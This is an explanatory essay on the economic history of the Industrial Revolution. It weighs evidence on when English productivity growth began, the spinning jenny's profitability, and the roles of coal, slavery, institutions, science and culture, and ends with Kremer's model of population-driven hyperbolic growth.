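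Gregory Clark's estimates show no such start, with English productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. He derives productivity, like GDP, from wages, land rents and the income from capital, because any extra output from the same inputs must become someone's income. Bouscasse and colleagues use Clark's own wage data, so wages don't explain the disagreement. His 2010 series contained an error, which he later corrected, that lowered productivity by about 22 percent between 1540 and 1550. His estimates of early land rents are also unstable, falling by 32 percent between 1250 and 1500 in his 2010 series but rising by 45 percent in his 2016 series. He also assumes a fixed working year, which Broadberry disputes. Clark's flat result is hard to reconcile with Allen's estimate that TFP in farming rose by 162 percent between 1500 and 1850.

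Broadberry's series differs in the other direction, with GDP per capita growing 0.18 percent a year and slightly more than doubling between the 1270s and 1700. More days of work per year and more capital can explain little of the rise before 1600, because days worked did not return to their level before the Black Death until the early seventeenth century, and capital probably grew slowly until then.

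Uncertainty in the wage-based estimate narrows the gap. The estimated range for growth before 1600 is −1 to 1 percent a decade. At 1 percent, productivity would have risen by about 42 percent between 1250 and 1600. Growth of 2 percent a decade after that would bring the total increase to about 73 percent by 1700. Slow growth in the Middle Ages is therefore possible, but the wage evidence gives little support for as much growth as Broadberry found.

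### Engels' Pause

Growth was also hard to see in wages. Between 1780 and 1840, British output per worker rose by 46 percent while the average real wage rose by only 12 percent, according to *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009). The title refers to this lag in wages and to Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English workers in 1845. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Economists now cite the pause in debates over whether workers will gain from automation and AI.

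Real wages fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, even though productivity was rising. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute this to population growth. More people were working a fixed amount of land, which roughly cancelled out the effect of higher productivity on wages.

Allen explains it by a shortage of capital. The new industries needed machines, and the growing towns needed houses and roads. Labour could not easily replace any of these. He estimates that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other, was only about 0.2 in 1810. At such a low value, producing more requires more of both. Demand for capital therefore rose faster than its supply, and the profit rate climbed from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent in the middle of the nineteenth. Capital's share of national income rose from 20 to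 over 40 percent, while labour's fell from about 60 to 50 percent.

In Allen's account, high profits eventually ended the pause. Workers saved almost nothing, but capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, so a larger profit share paid for more investment. By the middle of the century, the capital stock had caught up with the new technology, and wages began to rise in line with output.

Allen tested the explanation by simulating the British economy with and without each cause. When he held productivity growth at its pre-industrial rate, the economy didn't grow and inequality didn't change. When he removed population growth, the pause disappeared, because Britain no longer had to equip so many extra workers. But population growth alone can't explain the pause, since the population grew as fast after 1860 as before and wages rose anyway. Both accounts therefore depend on a growing population,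 but differ over whether land or capital was the scarce input.

The pause may also have been smaller than Allen's figures suggest. ITIF (2020), an American think tank, cites Crafts's estimates that real wages rose by 12 percent and GDP per worker by 16 percent between 1770 and 1820. On those figures, wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did. Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, also finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Wages roughly kept up with productivity when he measured them against the prices of what workers produced, but the prices of what workers bought rose faster. If he is right, capitalists gained much less at workers' expense than Allen argues.

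Population growth had lowered wages in earlier centuries, so stagnant wages were also an improvement. Crafts (2021) suggests in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution* that even slow wage growth was a good outcome while the population was growing so fast.

### What people could see at the time

The takeoff was slow by modern standards. In Crafts' figures, growth in output per hour first reached 2 percent a year in 1856–73, about a century after the traditional start of the Industrial Revolution and 250 years after productivity probably began to rise.

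Even with six centuries of data, economists can date the start of growth only to within several decades. People living through it had much less information. Productivity grew 2 percent a decade, less than the model's typical temporary swing of about 4 percent, so two decades of progress would have looked much like a run of good harvests. People could have taken a longer rise in incomes for another golden age that would end as earlier ones had.

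Malthus published his theory of population in 1798, when growth had probably been under way for almost two centuries. He expected any gain in wages to disappear as the population grew. Karl Marx also expected wages to stagnate, though he blamed labour-saving machines. He and Engels published the *Communist Manifesto* in 1848, around the time British real wages began their longest sustained rise.

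## Did coal, high wages or colonies cause the takeoff?

Coal, high wages and colonies probably all contributed to British growth, but none accounts for the whole takeoff. High wages relative to the price of machines may explain why spinning machines spread in Britain before France. Coal mainly helps explain why growth continued in the nineteenth century, when Britain would otherwise have run short of land. Colonies and slavery made Britain richer, but the direct gain looks small compared with the growth that followed. Timing is a problem for all three explanations, because English productivity probably began rising around 1600, long before spinning machines, steam-powered factories or American cotton.

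### Why the spinning jenny paid in England

Robert Allen argues that Britain industrialised first because its labour was expensive and its coal was cheap. A machine that does the work of several people saves more money where wages are high. In *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* (2007), Allen compared wages with the yearly cost of equipment in interest and wear. At the end of the Middle Ages, the ratio was about the same in England and France. By the eighteenth century, it was up to two and a half times as high in England as in France.

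Allen's test case is the spinning jenny, which James Hargreaves, an illiterate Lancashire weaver, invented in the mid-1760s. One hand-turned wheel drove a row of spindles, so one woman could spin many threads at once. A jenny with 24 spindles cost about 70 shillings, while a spinning wheel rarely cost more than one shilling. The idea was simple, and Allen estimates that developing it cost no more than £500. He therefore asks where that money was worth spending.

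The return on a jenny is the interest rate r at which the savings over its ten-year life just repay its price J:

J = sum of (w × ΔL − m) / (1 + r)^t, for t = 1 to 10

Here w is the spinner's daily wage, ΔL is the number of working days the jenny saves each year, and m is the yearly cost of repairs. Allen assumed that a typical woman spun for the equivalent of 100 full days a year and that the jenny tripled her output per hour. The same yarn then takes 33 days, so ΔL is 67.

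| | England (pence) | France (sous) |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the jenny | 840 | 2,800 |
| Daily wage | 6.25 | 9 |
| Value of 67 days saved | 417 | 600 |
| Yearly repairs | 84 | 280 |
| Net saving per year | 333 | 320 |
| Yearly return | 38 percent | 2.5 percent |

Spinning jennies earned a higher return in England than in France because a jenny cost 134 days' wages in England and 311 in France. Depending on the hours and output assumed, the return ranges from 12 to 59 percent in England and from below zero to 15 percent in France. Other investments earned about 15 percent. Allen's main estimate for India is −5 percent, but he had to infer the price of an Indian jenny from other prices.

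Britain reportedly had 20,070 spinning jennies by 1788, and France had about 900 in 1790. French producers knew about the machine. An official who promoted English methods in France sent his son to Lancashire in 1771 to get one, and the French government encouraged its use.

Critics objected to the assumption that a woman who bought a jenny would spin for only 33 days a year. They thought she would more likely keep working 100 days and make three times as much yarn, as Allen (2011) reports in *The Spinning Jenny*. That would triple the value of the labour saved and raise the French return to about 53 percent.

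Allen accepted that this was more realistic, but replied that spinning was only half the work. Somebody also had to clean the cotton, card it (comb it into loose strands) and wind the yarn, and the jenny made none of this faster. In *Spinning their Wheels* (2018), he estimates that spinning a pound of cotton by hand took one day and the other steps took 1.07 days. A jenny therefore cut the total from 2.07 days to 1.40. If one woman did every step within the same 100 days, these figures imply a return of about 22 percent in England, while a French spinner would recover only about half the price of her machine. A French woman who received her cotton already carded could still have made a good profit.

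### How much did spinners earn?

Allen's calculation also depends on the wages of spinners, who were mostly women and children working at home. He used estimates in which a full-time spinner earned 8 pence a day around 1750 and 12 pence around 1770, just as the new machines appeared. For *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, Humphries and Schneider collected over 2,500 wage observations from business accounts, workhouses, spinning schools and other records. Most spinners earned 3 to 4 pence a day, and their wages did not rise much before the jenny. For similar workers and fibres, wages in account books were about a third lower than those reported by pamphleteers and travellers, on whom Allen's estimates relied.

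Allen replied that most spinners worked part-time. He had always assumed they worked 40 percent of full time, and 40 percent of 8 pence is 3.2 pence, about what Humphries and Schneider found. He also argued that charities and spinning schools employed unusually slow workers. The data included only 60 observations for wool, the most common fibre, from the 160 years before 1730.

Humphries and Schneider's response, *Losing the Thread*, argues that many women spun for full days whenever they had fibre and no other work. It also questions whether anyone could spin a pound of cotton a day, as Allen assumes. Thomas Jefferson recorded how much the women he enslaved could spin, and his figures imply about half a pound of cotton a day, even if they worked from sunrise to sunset.

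The number of hours matters less for explaining why employers wanted machines. They paid by the pound of yarn, so hand spinning cost them the same whether a pound took one day or two. Humphries and Schneider gathered 2,187 of these piece rates and found no upward trend after allowing for the source, the fibre and the type of worker. Rates did not peak around 1760 either. Allen has since dropped the figure of 12 pence, and without it his wage series is flat from 1750 to 1779. Rising labour costs therefore do not explain why the jenny and two other major spinning machines appeared within about 15 years of each other.

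Allen's comparison with France is harder to reject using English evidence alone. If 3.5 pence was a full day's pay, the English return in the table falls from 38 to about 12 percent. But if women using jennies earned ten shillings a week, as Allen estimates, such low pay for spinning on a wheel would imply that the jenny raised output nearly sixfold, which would lift the return to about 21 percent. As Humphries and Schneider point out, a proper comparison would need records of payments to French spinners.

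### Low wages and skilled mechanics

*The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2023) compared English counties between the 1760s and the 1830s and found that the textile industry grew fastest where wages had been low and there were many skilled mechanics. Literacy, banks and distance from coal explained little of the difference between counties.

The details come from an earlier draft, Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020). They measured the share of men who worked in textiles in 1831 in each of 41 counties. To estimate the supply of skill before most of the factories existed, they used the 1851 census to count mechanics and toolmakers in their sixties by county of birth. Most of these men would have started their apprenticeships in the 1790s. The model explained about 70 percent of the variation in textile shares between counties, and its main predictors were mechanical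 skill, wages in the 1760s and access to markets. Other things equal, a county's textile share was about 21 percent larger if it had 10 percent more mechanics, and about 44 percent smaller if its wages were 10 percent higher.

Mills could also have attracted or trained the mechanics, even in the 1790s. Kelly and colleagues therefore predicted the supply of mechanics from the fees that watchmakers charged apprentices between 1750 and 1780. These fees were lower where many skilled masters competed for apprentices, and the mills of the 1790s could not have affected them. The results were similar, but with only 41 counties, the exact sizes of the effects remain uncertain.

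Gloucestershire dominated English woollen cloth in the mid-eighteenth century but had few mechanics. Its industry failed to mechanise, and West Yorkshire took over. The spinning jenny may not be representative of later machines. Any competent carpenter could build one, but Richard Arkwright's water frame, which spun with metal rollers and gears, needed the skills of clockmakers and toolmakers.

These findings do not settle why Britain industrialised before France, because a manufacturer could choose the cheapest part of England even if all of England was more expensive than France. Kelly and colleagues argue separately that English labourers ate better and did more work in a day, so their labour cost no more than French labour for the same amount of work. Highly skilled workers were cheaper in England, and some moved to France for better pay. Allen cites the height and diet of English workers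 as evidence of high wages, but it also fits the view that stronger workers earned more because they produced more.

*The Wheels of Change* (Mokyr, Sarid and van der Beek, 2022) argues that mechanical skills were a main reason why industry grew where it did. It studies millwrights, the specialist carpenters who built water-powered machinery, and traces their supply to the early adoption of technology. Joel Mokyr's wider explanation of the takeoff rests on the spread of useful knowledge, not only on prices and resources.

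### Coal and the limits of land

The historian E. A. Wrigley argued that coal freed Britain from a limit that had held back every earlier economy. In what he called an organic economy, nearly all energy comes from plants. People eat crops, draught animals eat fodder, and furnaces burn wood. More output needs more energy, and therefore more land. Coal let Britain use energy that plants had stored over millions of years.

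Wrigley estimated that an acre of woodland could supply about two tons of dry wood a year, which gives as much heat as one ton of coal. Britain mined about 15 million tons of coal in 1800. Getting the same heat from wood would have taken 15 million acres of woodland, or about a quarter of Great Britain. By the mid-1850s coal output was over 60 million tons, and the woodland needed would have been larger than the whole island.

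This is mainly an explanation of why growth lasted, and it fits Bouscasse and colleagues' finding that land became less important in production after 1760.

Coal is a less convincing explanation for the first factories. Water supplied about 70 percent of industrial power in 1800 and coal about 20 percent, according to figures cited by Kelly and colleagues. Steam power spun at most a quarter of Lancashire's cotton. Water wheels needed no fuel and cost about a quarter as much to install as steam engines of the same power. Early steam engines also ran too unevenly for spinning.

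Kelly and colleagues think coal mattered earlier as a source of heat. Metalworkers had used it in their forges since the Middle Ages, and their trades became concentrated near suitable coal. Lancashire made watches, Sheffield made steel, and Birmingham made goods ranging from locks to guns. Workers in these places later used their skills to build machines. James Watt could not get a well-fitting cylinder for his steam engine until he moved from Scotland to Birmingham in 1774. Coal could therefore have helped the cotton industry by supporting the trades that trained its mechanics, even though distance from a coalfield does not predict where the mills grew.

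Gregory Clark and David Jacks argued in 2007 that coal output grew mainly because demand rose, and that it could have grown the same way before 1760. They also found that landowners earned little from their coal, and concluded that the coalfields added almost nothing to national income. But low rents may only mean that coal was plentiful, since even an essential resource is cheap when there is enough of it. Their argument about timing is harder to answer, because the coal was in the ground long before output grew.

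Allen argues that cheap coal also shaped the steam engine. The first engines, which pumped water out of mines, burned about 45 pounds of coal to produce one horsepower for an hour. They were profitable mostly at coal mines, where fuel cost almost nothing, so Britain's cheap coal helps explain why steam power developed there. Engineers eventually cut the figure to about two pounds, which made steam worthwhile in countries where coal was expensive and helps explain how industry spread.

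### American land and the Yangzi delta

Kenneth Pomeranz applied Wrigley's reasoning to China in *The Great Divergence* (2000). He argued that Britain and the Yangzi delta were both running short of land in the eighteenth century, and that Britain escaped this shortage through two pieces of luck. Its coal lay close to its towns and ports, while China's largest deposits were in the north-west, far from the delta. Britain also had access to land in the Americas, where enslaved people grew much of its sugar and cotton.

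Pomeranz measured the second advantage in "ghost acres", the land Britain would have needed to produce its imports at home. Replacing its sugar with home-grown food would have taken one to two million acres around 1800. Replacing its American cotton with wool would have taken about 23 million acres of sheep pasture by 1830, more than all of Britain's farmland. The cotton figure overstates what Britain would have lost without America, because people would have bought much less cloth at the price of wool, and Britain could have bought more cotton from India or Egypt, though at a higher cost.

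Later income estimates also suggest that the gap between the two regions opened too early for American cotton to explain all of it. If incomes in the delta were 75 percent above the Chinese average, as Broadberry assumes, the Maddison figures imply that income per person there fell from about 2,700 dollars in 1700 to about 1,900 in 1820, while Britain's rose from 2,400 to 3,300. Britain imported very little cotton from the United States before the 1790s. Holland was already about 25 percent ahead of the delta in 1700.

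Pomeranz's argument explains the growth after the takeoff better than the takeoff itself. Between 1820 and 1870, British output per person grew by another three-quarters while the population rose quickly, and coal and imported cotton made this much easier.

### Slavery and empire

British ships carried more than three million captives from Africa to the Americas. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that profits from the slave trade and the plantations helped pay for the Industrial Revolution.

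Those profits can look small or large depending on what they are compared with. In 1972, the economic historian Stanley Engerman put profits from the slave trade in 1770 at about half a percent of British national income, using assumptions that favoured Williams. Barbara Solow replied in 1985 that the same sum equalled nearly 8 percent of all investment and 39 percent of investment in commerce and industry. Her figures show that the trade could have paid for a good deal of industry, but not that slave traders invested their profits in it. They also leave out profits from the plantations.

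Stephan Heblich, Stephen Redding and Hans-Joachim Voth looked for the effects inside Britain in *Slavery and the British Industrial Revolution* (2022). When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, it compensated the owners but not the people they had enslaved. The compensation claims show where slaveholders lived. Before the plantation economy expanded in the seventeenth century, areas that later had many slaveholders were much like other areas. By the 1830s they had less agriculture, more valuable property and more cotton mills nearby.

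Heblich, Redding and Voth used the weather on slave voyages to test whether slave wealth led to industrialization, because places that were already growing rich might have invested more in slavery. Bad weather lengthened some crossings, so more captives died, and the traders lost money and often left the business. These traders' home areas had less slave wealth generations later because of the weather, not the local economy, and they were also less industrial.

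They then used a model of the British economy to estimate that national income would have been about 3.5 percent lower without this wealth, though the effect on income in the areas most involved was more than 40 percent. The national figure equals about seven years of growth in output per person at the rate Broadberry found for 1700 to 1870, or about an eighth of the rise between 1700 and 1820. This is a one-time rise in the level of income, and it is too small to account for the change in the growth rate.

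The estimate covers only wealth invested in slavery. It leaves out other effects of slavery and empire, such as cheap cotton from plantations in the United States and the colonies' demand for British goods. Allen gives empire a larger role because he attributes Britain's high wages to a trade boom that its imperial policies created. On his view, colonies helped cause the high wages that made machines worth buying, so the colonial and high-wage explanations overlap.

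Other countries also had colonies and slavery. Portuguese and Brazilian ships carried more captives than British ones, and France owned Saint-Domingue (now Haiti), the richest sugar colony of the eighteenth century. Yet Portugal remained poor, and France industrialised later and more slowly than Britain. Colonial profits could pay for mills only where people knew how to build them and expected to make money from them.

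## Did institutions, science or culture cause the takeoff?

Secure property, scientific knowledge and respect for commerce probably did more to sustain British growth than to start it. English productivity began to rise around 1600, before Parliament controlled the Crown's finances and before science was of much use to industry. The 2024 Nobel prize in economics went to research on institutions, and half of the 2025 prize went to research on useful knowledge, but economists still disagree about how much institutions or knowledge contributed to the takeoff.

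### Parliament and the king's debts

Economists use "institutions" to mean the rules of a society and the bodies that enforce them, such as laws, courts and parliaments. North and Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that growth needs a government that cannot change the rules whenever it wants money. Suppose a mill costs £100 and earns £10 a year. If its owner sees a one-in-ten chance each year that the king will seize it, the expected loss of £10 a year equals the earnings, and the mill isn't worth building.

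A king's promise to respect property does little to reduce that risk, because in wartime a king who may lose his throne cares more about funding his army than about being able to borrow later. The Stuart kings of the seventeenth century raised most of their loans by threatening lenders. In 1604–05, the Crown borrowed £111,891 for one year, and it still owed more than £20,000 of that at the end of 1609.

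In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, James II lost the throne to his daughter Mary and her husband, William of Orange. From then on, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes or change the terms of its debts, and judges became independent of the Crown. Parliament represented the wealthy, so a default now needed the consent of those who stood to lose from it. North and Weingast looked for the effect of these changes in the government's borrowing.

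| Year | Government debt (£ million) | Interest on new loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.0 | 6 to 30 percent, short-term only |
| 1695 | 8.4 | 8 to 14 percent (1694) |
| 1697 | 16.7 | 6.3 percent |
| 1720 | 54.0 | 5 percent (1721) |
| 1730 | 51.4 | 3 percent (1731) |

A government that borrows more normally pays a higher interest rate. Here the rate fell while the debt rose fiftyfold, which suggests that lenders saw much less risk of default. Private finance also grew, from about 25 banks in London in the 1720s to 70 by 1800.

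But cheap government debt does not by itself show that the economy grew. The first surge of borrowing paid for a war with France, and money lent for war could not be invested in mills. North and Weingast acknowledged that data on general economic activity were too sparse for a major test of their thesis. In 1996, Gregory Clark attempted such a test, using returns on farmland and on loans secured by land. If property had become safer in 1688, investors should have accepted lower returns afterwards. Clark found no such drop and concluded that English property had been secure well before the revolution. The politician Edmund Burke had seen 1688 similarly. In 1790, as the essay *1689* recounts, he wrote that the revolution's purpose was to preserve England's ancient laws and liberties.

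The evidence from transport supports North and Weingast better. The economic historian Dan Bogart found in 2011 that investment in roads and rivers rose substantially after the revolution, when the rights of the companies that improved them were better protected. He attributed some of the rise to the revolution.

### Growth before 1688

Timing is a bigger problem for the thesis. Bouscasse and colleagues point out that productivity growth began almost a century before the Glorious Revolution. Their estimate leaves some chance that growth started later, and their model could not detect a second, smaller rise after 1688 because it allows only one change in the growth rate before 1810.

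North and Weingast's own claim is compatible with an early start. They wrote that the English economy was already expanding, and that the limits on government had to change for development to continue. Caprettini (2025), in *Nobel Prize in Economics*, calls earlier periods of growth "efflorescences" and writes that none lasted more than a few generations before war, epidemics or natural disasters wiped out the gains. A king who seized wealth in every war could have ended England's growth too. This version of the argument is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe an eighteenth-century England in which the Stuarts kept their powers.

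Growth may also have helped bring about the reforms, as Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson argued in *The Rise of Europe* (2005). They found that western Europe's lead between 1500 and 1850 came largely from countries that traded across the Atlantic, especially from their Atlantic ports. The profits from this trade were too small to explain the lead directly, but they enriched merchants outside the royal court, who then had the money and motive to limit the king's power. This happened in Britain and the Netherlands, where rulers were already fairly weak. In Spain and Portugal, the crown controlled overseas trade, so the profits strengthened the crown.

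In this account, some growth came first, then limits on monarchs, then more growth, which fits a start around 1600 quite well. But only five countries were Atlantic traders (the fifth is France), so the contrast between strong and weak monarchs depends on very few cases. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson also had to score each ruler's powers from historical encyclopedias, while already knowing which countries later became rich.

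The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the 2024 economics prize to Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson for research on how institutions form and affect prosperity (*The Prize in Economic Sciences 2024*, 2024). Much of that research concerned former colonies. In a 2001 paper, they compared 64 of them and found lower incomes today where European settlers had died in large numbers. They argued that Europeans avoided settling in such places and instead set up institutions to extract wealth, and that these institutions lasted. The economist David Albouy objected in 2012 that they had assigned 36 of the 64 countries death rates from other countries. Even if the finding holds, it mainly explains why some countries stayed poor after others had shown how to grow, and does little to explain the first takeoff.

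Better institutions also can't drive growth indefinitely by themselves. In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) points out that trade and institutional reform both have diminishing returns. Once a farmer's land is safe from seizure and easy to sell to whoever can use it best, further protection adds little. Such reforms raise the level of income, but they can raise the growth rate for longer only if they also lead people to keep inventing.

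### Knowing how and knowing why

Joel Mokyr received half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for his work on what makes invention continue. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the other half for modelling how new products displace old ones. The prize committee's scientific background paper, *Sustained economic growth through technological progress* (2025), notes that innovation has occurred since ancient times, but growth driven by it has lasted only about two centuries. Windmills and the printing press, for example, did not start a continuous rise in incomes.

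Mokyr explains the difference with two kinds of knowledge. Prescriptive knowledge is instructions for doing something, such as a recipe or a set of drawings. Propositional knowledge is an understanding of why it works. A brewer who understands fermentation can predict which changes to a recipe are worth trying, while one who knows only the recipe has to rely on trial and error. Without such understanding, inventors spent years trying to build perpetual-motion machines and turn other metals into gold, and useful inventions often led to no further advances.

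Scientific theory and practical knowledge began to reinforce each other after the Scientific Revolution, according to the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025). Scientists of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries began to insist on precise measurement and repeatable experiments. The steam engine was an early example of how this helped inventors. In the first engines, cold water condensed steam inside a cylinder, leaving a partial vacuum, and the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down. That design makes sense only to someone who knows that air has weight, which experiments had shown in the 1640s. Steelmakers later benefited from learning how oxygen removes carbon from molten iron. The Nobel essay adds that AI could strengthen this exchange between theory and practice.

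Culture also matters in Mokyr's account. *A Culture of Growth* (2016) describes a "Republic of Letters", a network of European scholars who exchanged letters and books across borders and competed for reputation by publishing their discoveries. Europe's political divisions protected them, because a thinker in trouble with one ruler could move to another's territory. During the eighteenth-century Enlightenment, a growing number of educated people came to believe that such discoveries could improve ordinary life. Lectures, journals and local societies spread this knowledge to manufacturers, and Britain had enough skilled artisans to turn designs into working machines.

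New machines also threatened people's livelihoods, so growth needed a government that would not let those people block the machines. The Nobel essay describes the British Parliament as a place where interest groups could reach compromises, which somewhat understates its use of coercion. In 1812, while textile workers known as Luddites were smashing machines, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death.

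### Did the early inventions need science?

Econlib, an American economics website, points out that many innovations of the Industrial Revolution required only practical knowledge. Hargreaves, for example, developed the spinning jenny by tinkering. General education doesn't explain the takeoff either. Only 11 percent of British children were enrolled in primary school in 1855, while Scandinavia, where nearly everybody could read by 1800, remained poor.

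The dates are also a problem for Mokyr's explanation. The University of Glasgow's *History shows importance of strong foundations as AI booms* (2025) dates the end of the Church's and other authorities' tight control over scientific inquiry to the second half of the sixteenth century. That is early enough for a start in 1600, but freer inquiry took much longer to produce anything useful to a weaver. Isaac Newton published his laws of motion only in 1687.

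Mokyr replies that science mattered most for the inventions that came after the textile machines. Those machines, built by trial and error, could have given Britain a one-time gain, as earlier inventions had. Chemicals, cheap steel and electricity kept growth going in the nineteenth century, and they depended much more on knowing why things worked. He also thinks that mechanics were closer to science than the story of Hargreaves suggests. In a sample of 759 British engineers and mechanics that he and Ralf Meisenzahl collected, more than half had belonged to a scientific society or published on their work. Such people were more likely to leave records, so the share among all mechanics was probably lower.

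Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014), in *Human Capital and Industrialization*, tested Mokyr's idea with sales of the *Encyclopédie*, a French collection of scientific and technical knowledge. An edition of 1777–79 cost about half a year of a carpenter's wages, so the middle class could afford it but most workers could not. One of its publishers secretly kept a list of sales by city, including 7,081 in France. Squicciarini and Voigtländer used subscribers per inhabitant to estimate how common scientifically minded people were in each of 193 cities. This measure was not correlated with local literacy, so they could separate the effect of a knowledgeable elite from that of basic education.

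Between 1750 and 1850, the population of cities with subscribers typically grew by about two-thirds, compared with less than a third in other cities. Larger cities were more likely to have at least one subscriber, but the gap remained when Squicciarini and Voigtländer compared cities of similar size. From 1700 to 1750, the gap was much smaller and not statistically significant, though a somewhat smaller gap is to be expected over a period half as long. Literacy was associated with higher income but did not predict growth.

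The reason seems to be that knowledgeable people helped firms adopt new technology. In their data on more than 14,000 French firms around the 1840s, firms in places that had had many subscribers were more productive in industries where British inventors had taken out many patents, but not in older industries.

Cities with more encyclopedia subscribers grew faster, and this doesn't seem to be only because rich cities bought more encyclopedias and built more factories. The number of noble families, a rough indicator of local wealth, predicted growth only where there were also many subscribers, and total book sales did not predict it at all. The study is good evidence that technical knowledge helped industry spread. It can't explain why industry began in Britain, because French manufacturers initially relied largely on British technology. France was arguably ahead of Britain in theory, but Britain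 was better at applying it. Squicciarini and Voigtländer leave open whether knowledge was a fundamental cause or depended on culture, institutions or geography.

### The dignity of commerce

The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey argues that the decisive change was in how people talked about business. For most of history, elites honoured soldiers, courtiers and priests and looked down on trade. *Bourgeois Dignity* (2010) describes how first the Dutch and then the English began to respect merchants and inventors, and left them freer to try new things. Ambitious people could then go into business without losing status, and their neighbours were readier to accept the disruption it caused.

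McCloskey reaches this conclusion largely by elimination. She argues that other societies had saved, traded, conquered and protected property without growing as north-western Europe did, and that none of these could have made people many times richer. Her direct evidence comes from plays, novels and pamphlets, and from the changing meaning of words. "Honest", for example, once described a person of high standing and came to mean one who tells the truth and keeps a bargain.

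Ruling out causes one by one works only if there was a single cause. Secure property may have been necessary but not sufficient. Respect for merchants could also have resulted from their growing wealth. In 2023, Ali Almelhem and colleagues used a computer to analyze 173,031 works printed in England between 1500 and 1900. They found that writing about industry became more concerned with progress from the seventeenth century, so attitudes changed before the factories, but not clearly before productivity began to rise.

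### Did the rich spread their habits?

Gregory Clark proposed a much slower cultural change in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). In English wills from around 1600, the richest men left about twice as many surviving children as the poorest. The economy was hardly growing, so there were too few high positions for them, and many became small farmers, traders or labourers. Clark argues that upbringing, or perhaps genes, had given them the patience and hard work that made their parents rich, and that these traits spread through the population over centuries. He cites falling interest rates as evidence, because patient people save more readily and accept a lower return.

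Critics, including McCloskey, replied that such advantages fade quickly. If children keep half of their parents' advantage, only an eighth is left after three generations. Clark's later research on surnames suggests that families keep about three-quarters of their social status in each generation, which would leave about two-fifths. But families also pass on land and connections, so lasting status doesn't prove that they passed on habits.

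The figures on children are also disputed. In 2019, David de la Croix, Eric Schneider and Jacob Weisdorf included people who never married or had no children, both of which were common in the elite. On their count, the elite had no more surviving children than the lower classes, and the middle classes had the most. They think this middle-class advantage helped England grow, which keeps part of Clark's argument but has the habits of the middle classes spreading instead of those of the elite.

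Neither version explains why growth began around 1600 rather than a century earlier or later. Inherited traits also can't explain why countries with similar populations later grew at very different rates. North and South Korea shared a language, a culture and a long history until 1945, and the South is now many times richer. Differences in their governments and economic rules are a far more likely reason.

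### What started growth and what sustained it

Anything that started English growth had to be in place by about 1600. Printed books, rising literacy and expanding trade are all early enough. The Glorious Revolution, Newton's physics and the Enlightenment came too late, unless growth began later than estimated. They could still have kept growth from ending as it had elsewhere.

The Netherlands had several of these advantages first. According to North and Weingast, the Dutch were borrowing £5 million at 4 percent when the English Crown could borrow only small sums at up to 30 percent. Dutch merchants had great political influence, and Dutch scientists were among the best in Europe. Yet measured Dutch output per person did not grow between 1700 and 1820, so good credit and respect for merchants were evidently not enough to produce growth. Evidence from France also suggests that institutions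 were not the whole explanation. French cities with many *Encyclopédie* subscribers grew faster than others both before and after the Revolution, even though the country's institutions had changed greatly.

Such comparisons can rule out simple explanations, but they cannot show which combination of causes was needed, because there was only one original takeoff. Later countries could copy British machines, so we can't learn from their growth how it begins without an example to follow. Within Britain, Parliament's power, scientific knowledge, trade and coal use all increased over the same two centuries, and each correlates with rising output. If growth needed several of them at once, the loss of any one would have stopped it, so no calculation could assign each a separate share of the growth.

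The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) credited Mokyr, Aghion and Howitt with "having explained innovation-driven economic growth". Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025) calls that an overstatement but the prize fully deserved. Economists still can't say with confidence which policies would raise a rich country's growth by even half a percentage point a year.

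## Has growth been accelerating throughout history?

World population and total output grew faster and faster for thousands of years, but their growth rates have not risen since about the 1960s. Early doublings of the world economy probably took millennia, while the most recent took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019. Researchers disagree about whether growth accelerated continuously or in a few separate jumps, and the ancient figures are too unreliable to settle the question. Some researchers have used each interpretation to predict another acceleration.

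For most of this time, population growth accelerated while output per person hardly changed. The explanations in the last two sections mostly concern a few centuries of British history, whereas the theories in this section are meant to explain the whole record, including the long stagnation of incomes and the takeoff that ended it.

### More people, more ideas

Economists call ideas nonrival because any number of people can use the same idea at once, whereas only one farmer can use a plough at a time. Inventing something takes the same resources however many people will use it, and a larger population contains more potential inventors.

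Because ideas are nonrival, output can also grow faster than the other inputs. An economy with twice as much land, labour and equipment could produce twice as much by copying what it already does, since the same ideas work on the second farm as on the first. If it also has better ideas, output more than doubles.

The economist Michael Kremer combined this with the Malthusian assumption that extra output turns into extra people. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from a production function much like the one used above for English wages. With the amount of land fixed, output is A × L^(1−α), where A is technology, L is population and α is the importance of land. Income per person is then A × L^(−α). Population grows until income falls back to a constant level, ȳ, so

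L = (A / ȳ)^(1/α)

If α is one-third, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 percent more people, and nobody ends up richer.

Kremer then assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. Technology therefore grows at a rate of g × L, where g is research productivity per person. Population grows 1/α times as fast as technology, which gives

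growth rate of population = (g / α) × L

A population twice as large therefore grows at twice the percentage rate. Under exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time, but under this pattern, called hyperbolic growth, each takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the next take 500, 250, 125 and so on. These times add up to 2,000 years, at which point the formula gives an infinite population.

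The result does not depend on ideas staying equally easy to find. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, and α is one-third, the population growth rate is proportional to L^(2/3), so growth still accelerates, but less sharply.

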